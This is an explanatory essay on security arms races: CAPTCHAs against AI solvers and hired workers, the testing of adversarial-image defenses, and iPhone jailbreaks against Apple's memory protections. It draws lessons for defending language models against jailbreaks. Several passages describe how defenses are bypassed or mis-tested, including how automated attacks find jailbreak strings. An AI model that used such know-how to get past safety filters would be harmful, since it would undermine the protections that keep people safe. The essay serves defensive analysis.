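Google announced the "I'm not a robot" checkbox in December 2014. Clicking it is only a small part of the test. Rijo explains that a script in the page records how the visitor moves the cursor, scrolls and types. It also collects information about the browser, the type of device, the reputation of the internet address and any Google cookies, which are small files that record earlier visits. Google's servers use this evidence to estimate how suspicious the visitor is. Suspicious visitors get a picture puzzle, while the rest get a check mark at once.

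In some picture puzzles, the visitor must choose which of nine separate images contain, say, a fire hydrant. Others show one photograph cut into 16 squares. These puzzles were supposed to replace a task that programs had mastered with one that was still difficult for them.

Google's picture puzzles had started to fail within two years. Sivakorn and Gottlieb recount that in 2016, Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis used image-recognition networks to solve 70.78% of them, in 19 seconds each. They also found that Google let people with well-established accounts skip the pictures. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer raised the success rate to 100%. They found no significant difference between the number of puzzles that people and bots had to solve. They also found evidence that the system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, which would suggest that the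 pictures contributed little to deciding who was human.

Those programs still needed training on particular kinds of object. The free models that Sivakorn and Gottlieb used can look for any object by name without such training. They ran the models in 500 live sessions, each in a fresh browser with no history and no Google account, so that the browser's reputation couldn't help. The models passed 463 sessions, or 92.6%, usually in about a minute.

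Its accuracy on single puzzles was much lower in offline tests, at 58% for separate images and 43.5% for divided photographs. It passed so often partly because Google lets visitors try more than once. If attempts were independent and one success were enough, a solver with 43.5% accuracy would pass within five attempts about 94% of the time. Google also seems to accept slightly wrong answers, since people disagree about whether a motorcycle's rider counts as part of the motorcycle. Both allowances help real visitors as well as attackers.

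Very capable AI models still fail some puzzles. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of a Claude model so powerful that Anthropic restricts access to it. When asked to find the shape that didn't match the others, the model kept rechecking the images until the puzzle expired. *CaptchaMind* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of varied CAPTCHAs on which the best AI agents succeeded only about 40% of the time, far less often than people.

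This is weak evidence that puzzles can recover. A 40% success rate is far above the 1% at which researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken. The agent that got stuck was also a slow, general-purpose one. In offline tests by Sivakorn and Gottlieb, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 95.5% of the separate-image puzzles but took 38 seconds on average. Some live sessions ended because reCAPTCHA's two-minute limit ran out. An attacker can use a smaller, faster program or go back to hiring people.

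### People against the bots

By 2023, automated solvers were beating people on older CAPTCHAs too. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), 1,400 participants solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use. Rijo, who attributes the study to Searles, Tsudik and colleagues, reports that people read distorted text correctly 50% to 84% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for automated solvers.

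*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) followed more than 3,600 users of a large public university's account system for 13 months. These users, who had a real reason to get through, got better at the checkbox with practice, and their solving time depended on whether they were opening an account or recovering a password. The paper concludes that websites should stop using reCAPTCHA v2 and similar tests.

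### Scoring visitors without asking them anything

Google had already launched a version with no puzzle, reCAPTCHA v3, in October 2018. It gives each visit a score between 0.0 (probably a bot) and 1.0 (probably a person). The visitor's browser receives a short-lived token, which the website's server sends to Google to get the score. The website's operator decides how to use the score. Most use 0.5 as the cutoff, according to Rijo, but a bank might require a higher score for a money transfer than for a search.

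This removes the chore for most people, but the score depends on past activity that Google can see. Deleting cookies, blocking tracking or using a new device makes a person's browser resemble the fresh ones in which Sivakorn and Gottlieb ran their solver, and reCAPTCHA v2 consistently gave those a puzzle. On free accounts, v3 also returns a score of 0.9 for everyone after a million checks in a month and gives no visible warning, so a website hit by a very large wave of bots could lose its protection without noticing.

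Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the web, launched a rival called Turnstile in September 2022. Turnstile runs most of its checks in the background, and Cloudflare offered it free even to websites that weren't its customers. Cloudflare reported that the change cut its own use of challenges by 91% and the average time people spent on one from 32 seconds to about one second.

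For users, that is a large improvement. Its effect on attackers is less clear, because solving services sell passes for the invisible tests too. On xpay's list, a thousand passes cost $1.00 for reCAPTCHA v3 and $1.20 for Turnstile, only slightly more than the $0.80 for reCAPTCHA v2's picture puzzles. The real difference may be larger, because list prices don't show how often a pass works or how soon the website catches the bot afterward.

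Another approach makes every visitor's computer do some work instead of trying to tell people from programs. Anubis, a free tool that the software developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, makes the browser search for a number whose hash, a kind of scrambled fingerprint, begins with a set number of zeros. The browser can find such a number only by guessing. If the hash must begin with n binary zeros, this takes 2ⁿ guesses on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The difficulty is therefore adjustable, which von Ahn and colleagues knew was not true of their AI puzzles. But a cheap phone has to do the same computation as an attacker's server, and takes longer to do it. The method suits websites that want to deter programs that request millions of pages, each worth almost nothing to the program's operator.

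### Letting a device vouch for its owner

Private Access Tokens let a website rely on proof about a visitor's device, called attestation, instead of guessing about the visitor. Apple introduced them in 2022 with iOS 16 and macOS Ventura. When a website asks for a token, Apple confirms that the device is genuine, and a token issuer signs the token. The website can then check the signature without showing a puzzle.

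The underlying protocol, Privacy Pass, uses a blind signature so that the signer can't follow people around the web. In simplified form, the device picks a random number m for the token and another random number r to hide it. The issuer has a public key (n, e) and a secret key d. All the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by n:

1. The device sends m × rᵉ, which looks random to the issuer.
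2. The issuer signs it by raising it to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r.
3. The device divides by r and has mᵈ, a valid signature on m.
4. The website raises mᵈ to the power e, gets m back, and knows the signature is real.

The issuer never saw m, so it can't link the token the website received to the device that requested it. The website learns only that the visit came from some genuine device.

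A genuine device is not necessarily an honest visitor, though. An attacker can buy phones, and hired workers have phones of their own. Let D be the price of a phone, k the number of times it can vouch for someone before the issuer or the website cuts it off, and w the worker's pay for each use. Then

cost per pass = w + D/k

If a $60 phone is limited to ten passes, each pass costs the attacker over $6, thousands of times the price of a solved CAPTCHA. If the limit is 100,000, the phone adds only $0.0006 per pass, and the attacker is again paying mainly for labor. Security therefore depends on limiting how many passes each device can get, which is hard to enforce when tokens are designed so that nobody can link them.

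*Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a challenge that requires a suspicious visitor to scan a QR code. Google intends the challenge to make automated fraud "economically unviable." This is the reasoning of Motoyama and colleagues, with the phone as the source of the cost. A hired worker can scan a code as easily as type a word, so the challenge will not raise prices much unless Google limits how many codes each phone can scan.

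Google was also testing a check that uses the visitor's webcam. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) explains that the visitor waves or makes another gesture, and the system analyzes the position of the hand. *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (James, 2026) reports that testers got past it with a stock photo. Better software might fix that. A more lasting problem is that the system goes back to picture and audio puzzles for anyone who can't perform the gesture. It needs an alternative because many people have no webcam or can't move their hands in the required way, but attackers can choose the alternative too. Sivakorn and Gottlieb make the same criticism of the puzzles that appear after a poor v3 score, which they consider the weakest part of the system.

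### One credential per person

Proof of personhood would limit the supply directly by giving each person one credential. The credential shows that its holder is a real person who has not already registered, without revealing who they are. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, does this by scanning people's irises. Other proposals would rely on government documents or on people vouching for one another. A well-designed credential gives the holder a different pseudonym at each website, so that a website can ban a person for good, but websites can't link that person's pseudonyms by comparing records.

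Limiting each person to one personhood credential per website would change the labor market more than any puzzle could. At 12 seconds each, one worker can solve 2,400 CAPTCHAs in an eight-hour day, but the same worker could supply only one credential for a given website. If people sold theirs for $10, opening an account would cost 10,000 times the current tenth of a cent. Attackers would still get some credentials from sellers and thieves, but they would run out of willing sellers far sooner than they would run out of people to solve CAPTCHAs.

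The credential depends on a very large registration system. Somebody has to check irises or documents and decide what happens when a scan fails or a credential is stolen. People who can't or won't register lose access to whatever requires the credential. This is plainly too much to ask of someone who wants to comment on a blog.

### When the bot is a customer

All of these methods assume that website owners want to admit people and block programs, which was often wrong by 2026. Rijo reports that automated requests made up 57.4% of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in one week of June 2026. Many came from uninvited software, but some came from AI agents working for people who wanted to compare prices or book a ticket. A CAPTCHA that stops such an agent turns away a paying customer, yet it lets through the hired solvers in a CAPTCHA workshop because they are human.

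Websites are therefore starting to check which agent is visiting and decide whether to allow it. Under Web Bot Auth, a new technical standard, the company that runs an agent publishes a public key and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key, so a website can verify that the requests came from that company's agent. According to Zhen, Google's Fraud Defense uses these signatures along with older signals. A website's owner can then write rules that allow or block visitors based on their risk score, the type of automation and the agent's identity. For example, a shop might let a known agent browse and pay but not open accounts.

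A signature identifies a bot's operator but doesn't show why the bot is visiting. An honest company's agent can work for a dishonest customer, and the website then depends on the company to deal with that customer. Attackers can also leave their bots unsigned. Signed identities therefore help mainly if the website treats unsigned visitors more strictly, and some of those visitors are ordinary people with unusual browsers.

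### Who gets locked out

CAPTCHAs burdened users too. They took time to solve, and picture puzzles shut out blind users unless the website provided an audio version, which attackers could then target. The replacements are much less trouble for most people, but they put more of the burden on a minority.

In 2026 that minority included people who use versions of Android without Google's software, often for privacy. McNeal reports that reCAPTCHA began to require a recent version of Google Play Services on Android phones, which is a serious problem for users of GrapheneOS and similar systems. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Doctorow (2026) objects in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* that companies could use Google's mobile verification to block these people altogether. These users have done nothing suspicious, but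 their phones lack approval from Google, which runs the test.

EFF had made a related argument against an earlier Google plan, Web Environment Integrity, under which browsers would send websites a signed description of the user's device. EFF's *WEI?* points out that users could refuse to send the description but could no longer alter it. It argues that the main benefits would go to commercial websites, and would reach users only if those websites spent the extra profit on better service. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* warns that the plan would end the web's openness to any browser or device.

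Attestation also lets whoever runs it collect data. Kushnir (2026) argues that Google learns from every successful Fraud Defense check that a particular certified device visited a particular website at a particular time. Kushnir's company sells a competing CAPTCHA and so has an interest in the criticism. The risk depends on the design, because blind signatures allow attestation without creating such a record. A company that doesn't use them is choosing a design that lets it keep one.

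The objection about exclusion is harder to answer with better cryptography. If websites accept visitors without an approved device, attackers will pose as such visitors. If they don't, the makers of phones and operating systems decide who can use the web. A reasonable compromise is to ask for strong proof only where abuse would do a lot of harm, such as when someone moves money or opens their hundredth account, and to let people read without it.

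### A retreat to a better position

Defenders lost the CAPTCHA race. By 2026, a free program on a laptop was passing Google's version more than 90% of the time. CAPTCHAs still impose a small cost on attackers who pay to have them solved. The retail price has stayed near $1 per thousand since 2010, even though AI now does most of the solving and people handle only the cases where its confidence is low. That price is stable but too low to help defenders much, because a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA protects only things worth less than that to an attacker.

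Background scoring was mainly an orderly retreat from the puzzle. It helped users a great deal but hardly changed the listed price of a pass. Google reports that its wider system has cut account takeovers by an average of 51%, which suggests that following a visitor from login to checkout catches fraud that a single test on entry would miss. But Google sells the product, and its announcement doesn't explain how it measured the reduction.

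Checking whether a visitor has something scarce is more promising than setting a puzzle. Phone numbers, certified devices, personhood credentials and an operator's reputation are all scarce, and a website can stop trusting any of them after one abuse. An attacker who can solve every puzzle still has to replace whatever the website has blocked. Better AI vision doesn't by itself weaken this defense, which works against hired people as well as programs. The defense does weaken if scarce credentials become cheap to rent, a problem that AI developers who check their users' identities also face. It also requires a website to remember something about its visitors, which distorted-letter puzzles didn't.

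## Adversarial images: the long effort to defend image classifiers

By the mid-2010s, neural networks could recognize letters and objects well enough to defeat CAPTCHAs, but they also made mistakes that no person would make. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, and in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a good one give the wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. They have since built hundreds of classifiers meant to resist adversarial examples and have tested them under fixed rules for years. Nobody has yet tested jailbreak defenses under fixed rules for that long.

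### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a simple explanation in 2014. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "cat" by multiplying each number by a weight w and adding up the results. If an attacker may change each number by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every number the full distance in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by

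ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

For a small picture of 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights all of size m and ε equal to 8/255 (about 3% of the scale), the attack lowers the score by about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by less than 2m. A classifier can therefore do well on grainy photographs and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but over very small changes they behave enough like it for the attack to work.

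### The standard contest

Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, such as horse, frog and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which gives the 3,072 numbers in the example. The attacker may change each value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters. The defender's score is robust accuracy, the share of test photographs the classifier still gets right after the attacker has altered each one within the limit.

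The limit is supposed to ensure that a picture of a horse still shows a horse. It leaves up to 17 possible values for each number, and so up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of each picture. That is far too many to check, so researchers run the best attacks they have. The resulting score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack can still lower it. A weak attack will produce a high score even if the defense is poor.

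### Training a classifier on attacks

The most durable defense is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as follows, with the CIFAR-10 limit filled in:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], where no value in δ exceeds 8/255 in size

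Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change to the picture. The classifier f has parameters θ, and the loss L is high when the classifier gives the wrong answer. In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change that maximizes the loss. In the outer part, the defender chooses θ to keep that loss low on average over all pictures, where E denotes the average.

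The computer attacks each training picture before the classifier learns from it. It starts with a small random change, then repeatedly adjusts the picture in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, bringing any pixel value that has changed too much back within the limit. It usually takes ten such steps, so each round of training needs about nine times as much computation. The classifier then learns to label the altered picture correctly, and the next round attacks the improved classifier.

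RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, lists Madry and colleagues' network at 44.04% robust accuracy. An ordinary network of similar design scores 0.0%, so the attacker can change its answer on every picture it would otherwise get right. But the defended network is less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 87.14% against 94.78% for the ordinary one.

### Three rounds of broken defenses

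Adversarial training took a lot of computation and left more than half of the pictures unprotected, so researchers looked for something better. One popular idea was a detector, a second program that spots altered pictures and rejects them, much as a safety classifier blocks suspicious requests. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors and defeated all of them. A detector that worked against existing attacks usually failed once the attacker looked for pictures that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

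The next year they and Athalye examined nine defenses that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had just accepted. Seven had looked stronger than they were because of a flaw in how their designers tested them. The three researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, also among the nine, withstood their attacks.

By 2020 most designers knew that they should test their defenses against an adaptive attacker, and many tried. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defenses whose designers had tried this and defeated them all. Usually the designers had stopped testing too early or attacked the wrong part of the system. One of the thirteen defenses changed the network so that only the strongest signals in each layer passed through. On RobustBench, a network with this defense has 18.50% robust accuracy under the standard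 tests and 7.40% under a longer attack. An attack designed for this defense reduced another such network to 0.16%.

Testing a defense well takes skill and a willingness to see one's own work fail. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Carlini mentions about 50 pages of written advice on how to do it. Incentives may also matter. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers among the works cited by 16 reviews of AI security. An attack paper needs only one success against one system, while the defense in a defense paper has to withstand everything critics try. Zhang adds that researchers often test attacks under conditions that favor the attacker, so published results can overstate the practical threat.

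### How a defense can look strong without being strong

The flaw in the seven ICLR defenses is called gradient masking. Standard attacks follow a slope. They calculate how the loss would change if each number in the picture moved slightly, then adjust the numbers accordingly. A defense can spoil this calculation without removing the adversarial examples. It might round the numbers off, so that the slope is zero almost everywhere, or add randomness, so that the slope points a different way each time. The attack then finds no adversarial examples, and the designers report a high score. An attacker can recover by replacing a step like rounding with a smooth approximation, averaging over the randomness, or attacking a similar undefended network and trying the resulting pictures on the defended one.

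Designers can mask gradients by accident. Talluri (2026) reports in *Auto-ART* that even a well-established variant of adversarial training does so under certain settings. Talluri also describes a more recent defense that used an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it. Earlier tests had miscalculated the gradient through the generator and sampled too little of its randomness. The protection collapsed once researchers corrected both mistakes.

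In 2020 Croce and Hein reduced the problem by releasing AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that AutoAttack was a response to published advice to use varied attacks and check that each had run long enough. Three of the attacks follow slopes in different ways. The fourth uses random search and needs only the classifier's outputs, so masking the slope doesn't stop it. When Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 defended classifiers, all but one scored lower than their designers had reported, often by more than ten points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

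But a fixed test can also miss weaknesses. RobustBench gives one 2021 defense 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record by several points. Its score fell to 64.20% when researchers also used pictures designed to fool the network it was built on. *MeanSparse* (2024) reported that an add-on that suppresses small variations inside a trained network raised the RobustBench record from 71.07% to 72.08%. An attack adapted to the add-on reduced the score to 68.94%, lower than the network had scored without it. The same happened when the add-on's designers applied it to the next record holder, with the adapted attack reducing the score from 75.28% to 73.10%. For this reason, RobustBench shows both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score from any known attack, and flags entries where AutoAttack may be unreliable.

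### Robust accuracy since 2018

The best-known figures make it possible to follow the defenders' real progress. The years are those of publication.

| Year | Main change | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No defense | 0.0% | 94.78% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabeled pictures | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | Much larger network | 65.87% | 91.10% |
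| 2021 | Better variation of training pictures | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures, revised network | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures, larger network | 73.71% | 93.68% |

Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network still led the ranking in April 2026. Defenders gained about 22 points between 2018 and 2020, about eight over the next four years, and none in the following two.

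These gains were real, unlike many of the earlier ones. No known attack does better than AutoAttack against the record holders of 2023 and 2024, and against those of 2020 and 2021 the best attacks do better by only one or two hundredths of a point. So the defenders hold a stable position here, but an attacker can still make even the best classifier fail on more than a quarter of these pictures, in a ten-category task that most people would find easy.

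Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. On a version of the test with 100 categories, the RobustBench leader reaches only 42.66%. Networks also resist mainly the kind of change they trained on. Talluri cites a study that tested 16 defended classifiers against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. The classifiers' average scores had improved, but they did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging combination of attack and strength for each one.

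### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

Ordinary accuracy, like a filter's false positive rate, measures what honest users lose. Defenders still give up some of it, even though robust and ordinary accuracy rose together in the table. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares defended classifiers with the best undefended one, which gets 99.50% of CIFAR-10 pictures right. The 98 defended classifiers in the comparison average 12.01 percentage points less, and the ten most robust average 5.85 points less. The RobustBench leader gets 6.32% of unaltered pictures wrong, more than twelve times the error rate of the best undefended classifier.

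That comparison overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary classifier also has a better design. When Bunzel compared each network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrank from 12.01 to 7.59 points. Undefended networks of roughly the leader's type reach 95% to 96%, so adversarial training probably lowers the leader's accuracy by only about two points. A company choosing a classifier would still care about the larger gap, since it could buy the more accurate one and accept the risk of attack.

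### Would more computing power solve it?

Adding data and larger networks produced most of the progress after 2018, so it was natural to ask how far this could go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network on synthetic pictures of varying number and quality, and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic pictures, it becomes

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, but E stays constant. When the researchers converted the loss back into robust accuracy, the curve flattened near 90%.

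Even that ceiling is out of reach this way. The record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting to about 90% would take around 10³⁰, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Their formula did help them use computing power more efficiently. One of their networks beat the previous record holder by about a point with the same amount of computation and less than a third of the parameters. They concluded that further progress would need better training methods and network designs.

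The ceiling exists because some attacked pictures are hard even for people to label. The team's best network got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures wrong, and three members of the team who tried to label those pictures often failed too. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the curve flattens out. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed what their labels said. In 39% of these invalid pictures, the attack had produced a recognizable object of the wrong kind, and most of the three labelers made the same mistake as the network.

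So the limit of 8/255 doesn't work as intended, at least when the target is a robust network. Some permitted changes turn a horse into something else, and no classifier should then be expected to answer "horse". When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid pictures, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rose to 96.46%. The remaining gap of 17 points is a real weakness in the network. The human figures are rough, though, because they come from three people who knew the research and the attack was tailored to the network. An attack tailored to human eyesight might have fooled people more often.

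### Defenses that come with a proof

Every score so far could fall if someone found a better attack. A certified defense avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no change to the image within a given limit can alter the classifier's answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019.

The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If nearly all the noisy copies come out as "cat", a small change to the original can't overturn the vote, because the noisy copies of the changed picture will look much like those of the original. Let σ be the strength of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. The answer is then guaranteed not to change for any alteration smaller than

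R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, is 0 at p = 50% and grows as p approaches 100%. R measures the total size of the alteration, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is about 0.32. An attacker who spread a change of that size evenly over all 3,072 numbers could change each by only about 1.5 steps out of 255. Covering the full 8 steps would require R = 1.74, and at this noise level all but about two in a trillion noisy copies would have to agree. With σ = 1, 96% agreement would be enough, but noise that strong would almost completely obscure the picture. A larger guarantee therefore requires stronger noise, which makes the classifier less accurate.

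The proof doesn't show that the classifier's answer is correct, only that it won't change, so a classifier that wrongly calls a dog a cat can have a certificate for "cat". The proof also doesn't cover alterations larger than R, such as rotating a picture or putting a sticker on a road sign, which can change some pixel values by far more. The user has to estimate p from a sample of thousands of network runs per picture, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

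Other methods prove robustness for the 8/255 limit directly. The RobustBench table includes one such network, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. The best attack on it leaves its accuracy at 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points too low. But the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly, about half as many as competing networks. Zhang notes that certified methods that work for small models often don't scale to larger ones. The software that checks the proofs can also be wrong. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established verification programs.

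Only a certificate of robustness gives the defender a final victory, because no later attack can overturn a correct proof. So far, defenders have obtained certificates only for small changes to an image, or for classifiers that few people would want to use.

### A forecast that came out too high

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. Professional forecasters predicted the best result that anyone would have achieved by June 30 of each of the next four years. Three of the questions concerned ability: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exams in many subjects (MMLU), and recognizing actions in video. The fourth was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. These were the forecasts and outcomes for the first year:

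| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only question on which the forecasters overestimated progress. They predicted an improvement of almost four points, but the record did not improve. That result was still within their range of uncertainty, while the MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving quickly while safety was improving slowly.

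One year of one contest is weak evidence, and the MATH result depended heavily on timing. A new model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about mathematics too. Later results are clearer. Steinhardt's second review, *AI forecasting two years in*, reports a MATH record of 69.6% by June 2023. The CIFAR-10 record did not pass the level forecast for 2022 until 2023, and has risen about three points since.

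The review also suggests why the two kinds of benchmark diverged. MMLU scores rose mainly because companies built larger general-purpose models, which they wanted for many other reasons. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula implies that scale alone adds little robustness. No one had a comparable commercial reason to spend heavily on defending classifiers of tiny photographs, so part of the difference may reflect a lack of effort. AI companies have much stronger reasons to stop jailbreaks.

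### From pictures to prompts

The lesson about testing applies fully to language models, and Nasr and colleagues found that researchers had forgotten it in much of their work on jailbreaks. They judge that language-model defenses are tested worse than image defenses were a decade earlier.

Defenses for language models are harder to test well than defenses for image classifiers. The values in a picture can change by tiny amounts, so a program can calculate which changes bring it closer to a successful attack. In the image contest, programs that needed little computation beat any human attacker. Text consists of separate words, and changing one can alter the model's behavior unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues describe a well-known automated attack that takes 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of only 20 tokens. Skilled people have routinely done better by trial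 and error. Language models therefore have no equivalent of AutoAttack, a standard test that takes little computation and usually gives reliable results. The need for skilled people has also made attacks more expensive, but OpenAI's use of machine-found jailbreaks against GPT-5.6 suggests that this protection is weakening.

Research on adversarial images also sets agreed limits on how an attacker may change a picture, so defenders know exactly which changes to train against, and a certificate can cover all of them. Someone writing a jailbreak may use any wording, language or story, so developers can't list the possible changes, and training on one family of attacks may do little against the next. Image classifiers that resist one kind of change often fail against another. A jailbreak does have to produce an answer that is of real use for something harmful, so a filter that checks answers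 has something to detect, however strange the request was.

Some requests will remain ambiguous, like the pictures that people couldn't label either. A student and someone planning an attack may ask the same question, word for word, about how a disease spreads. No classifier can tell the two apart from the text alone, so the developer needs other evidence, such as the user's identity or earlier requests.

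A company that runs a language model on its own servers can collect that evidence. The CIFAR-10 attacker has the classifier's parameters and unlimited attempts, and faces no penalty for failing, while a user of a commercial AI service can't see the parameters and risks a ban. Attackers can avoid some of these limits by practicing on an open-weight model and hoping the attack also works on the commercial one, just as images designed for one network also fooled the defense that lost seven points on RobustBench. But they eventually have to try the attack on the real service, where the company can see it.

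## iPhone jailbreaks: a race in which attacks grew expensive

An iPhone jailbreak removes Apple's limits on what software a phone may run. The AI term comes from phone owners, who began jailbreaking within weeks of the first iPhone's release in 2007. For about ten years, they could usually find a free tool. Such tools then became scarce for new phones, while brokers began offering millions of dollars for a new attack. The defenders of CAPTCHAs and image classifiers never made attacks nearly as expensive.

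### From free tools to secret ones

Early jailbreakers mostly wanted extra features. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that people used jailbreaks to record video before Apple allowed it and to install other companies' apps. In 2010 and 2011, owners could jailbreak some iPhones just by opening a web page. In February 2013, millions of people used a jailbreak tool called evasi0n within days of its release.

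These jailbreaks survived a restart. After iOS 9, released in 2015, nobody publicly demonstrated another jailbreak that could survive one on current hardware until October 2026. Owners had to rerun most later tools after every restart, and the tools increasingly worked only on older chips and older versions of iOS.

Better security only partly explains why free jailbreaking tools became scarce. Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and gradually added the features people had been jailbreaking to get, so fewer owners bothered. Publishing a tool also showed Apple what to fix. In May 2020 unc0ver's developers released a version for every current iPhone, and Apple fixed the flaw it used in under two weeks. Someone who found a useful flaw could instead sell it quietly. Free tools can therefore be scarce even when many flaws remain.

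### How Apple removed whole classes of attack

The oldest of the main defenses is code signing. When Apple approves an app, it adds a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute from the app's exact contents. The phone checks the signature before running the app, and changing a single byte makes the check fail. Attackers therefore have to take over a program that Apple has already approved instead of running their own.

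Sandboxing limits what attackers gain by hijacking an app. Each app can reach only its own files and a short list of services, so a hijacked browser can't read the owner's messages. The attacker needs another flaw to get out of the sandbox and usually one more to control the kernel, the core of the operating system. Attackers call such a series an exploit chain, and it stops working when Apple fixes any one of its flaws. If Apple fixes each flaw at a random time, after 12 months on average, a chain of four flaws lasts about three months on average.

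Most chains rely on memory errors, which let an attacker overwrite data that a program is using. Attackers often target pointers, stored addresses that can determine which instructions the processor runs next. In 2018 Apple introduced pointer authentication, which adds a short signature to the pointer's unused bits. An attacker who changes the address now needs a matching signature. If the signature has 16 bits, a random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of working, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program. But Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* acknowledges that small timing differences in the original version of pointer authentication could reveal a valid signature.

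That document introduces Memory Integrity Enforcement, a defense Apple built into the iPhone 17 in 2025 that targets the memory errors themselves. In one common error, a program writes past the end of its block of memory into the next block. In another, it keeps using a block after the system has reassigned it. The defense gives each small block a secret tag, and the processor allows access only to requests that carry the same tag. Neighboring blocks have different tags, and the system changes a block's tag before reusing it, so both errors produce a mismatch and the phone can stop the program at once. The tags have only four bits, so a blind guess would work about once in 16 tries. Apple therefore put much of its effort into keeping the tags secret.

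Spyware has long depended on such errors. Consumer Reports' *Apple's New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks* notes that Pegasus, a commercial spyware program, used three of them in one chain. Apple's own attack team spent five years trying to beat the new defense. The team tried to rebuild real exploit chains from earlier attacks, swapping in newer flaws where the old ones no longer worked, but could not rebuild any of them. Apple was testing its own product, but it at least tested against attackers who adapt.

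Apple also keeps old flaws from coming back. An iPhone will install a version of iOS only if Apple is currently signing that version, and Apple stops signing old versions soon after it releases new ones. An attacker therefore generally can't reinstall an older version to exploit a flaw that Apple has since fixed. In 2026 WinFuture reported that Apple had completely stopped downgrades from iOS 27 to iOS 26, but later reported that a roundabout way still existed.

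### The advantage of an exact rule

These defenses work because Apple can state exactly what it wants to forbid. Whether a signature is valid and whether a program owns a block of memory are both yes-or-no questions. No legitimate app needs to write into another program's memory or into a block it has given up, so the phone can block every such access it detects without stopping anything a user wanted to do. The defenses take up chip area and memory and slow the processor, but Apple could reduce this overhead through engineering.

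An exact rule also lets the defender act before anyone has found a particular flaw. Apple's engineers don't need to know which line of code contains the next overflow, because the tag check applies to every line. A filter trained on known jailbreaks, however, depends on new ones resembling them.

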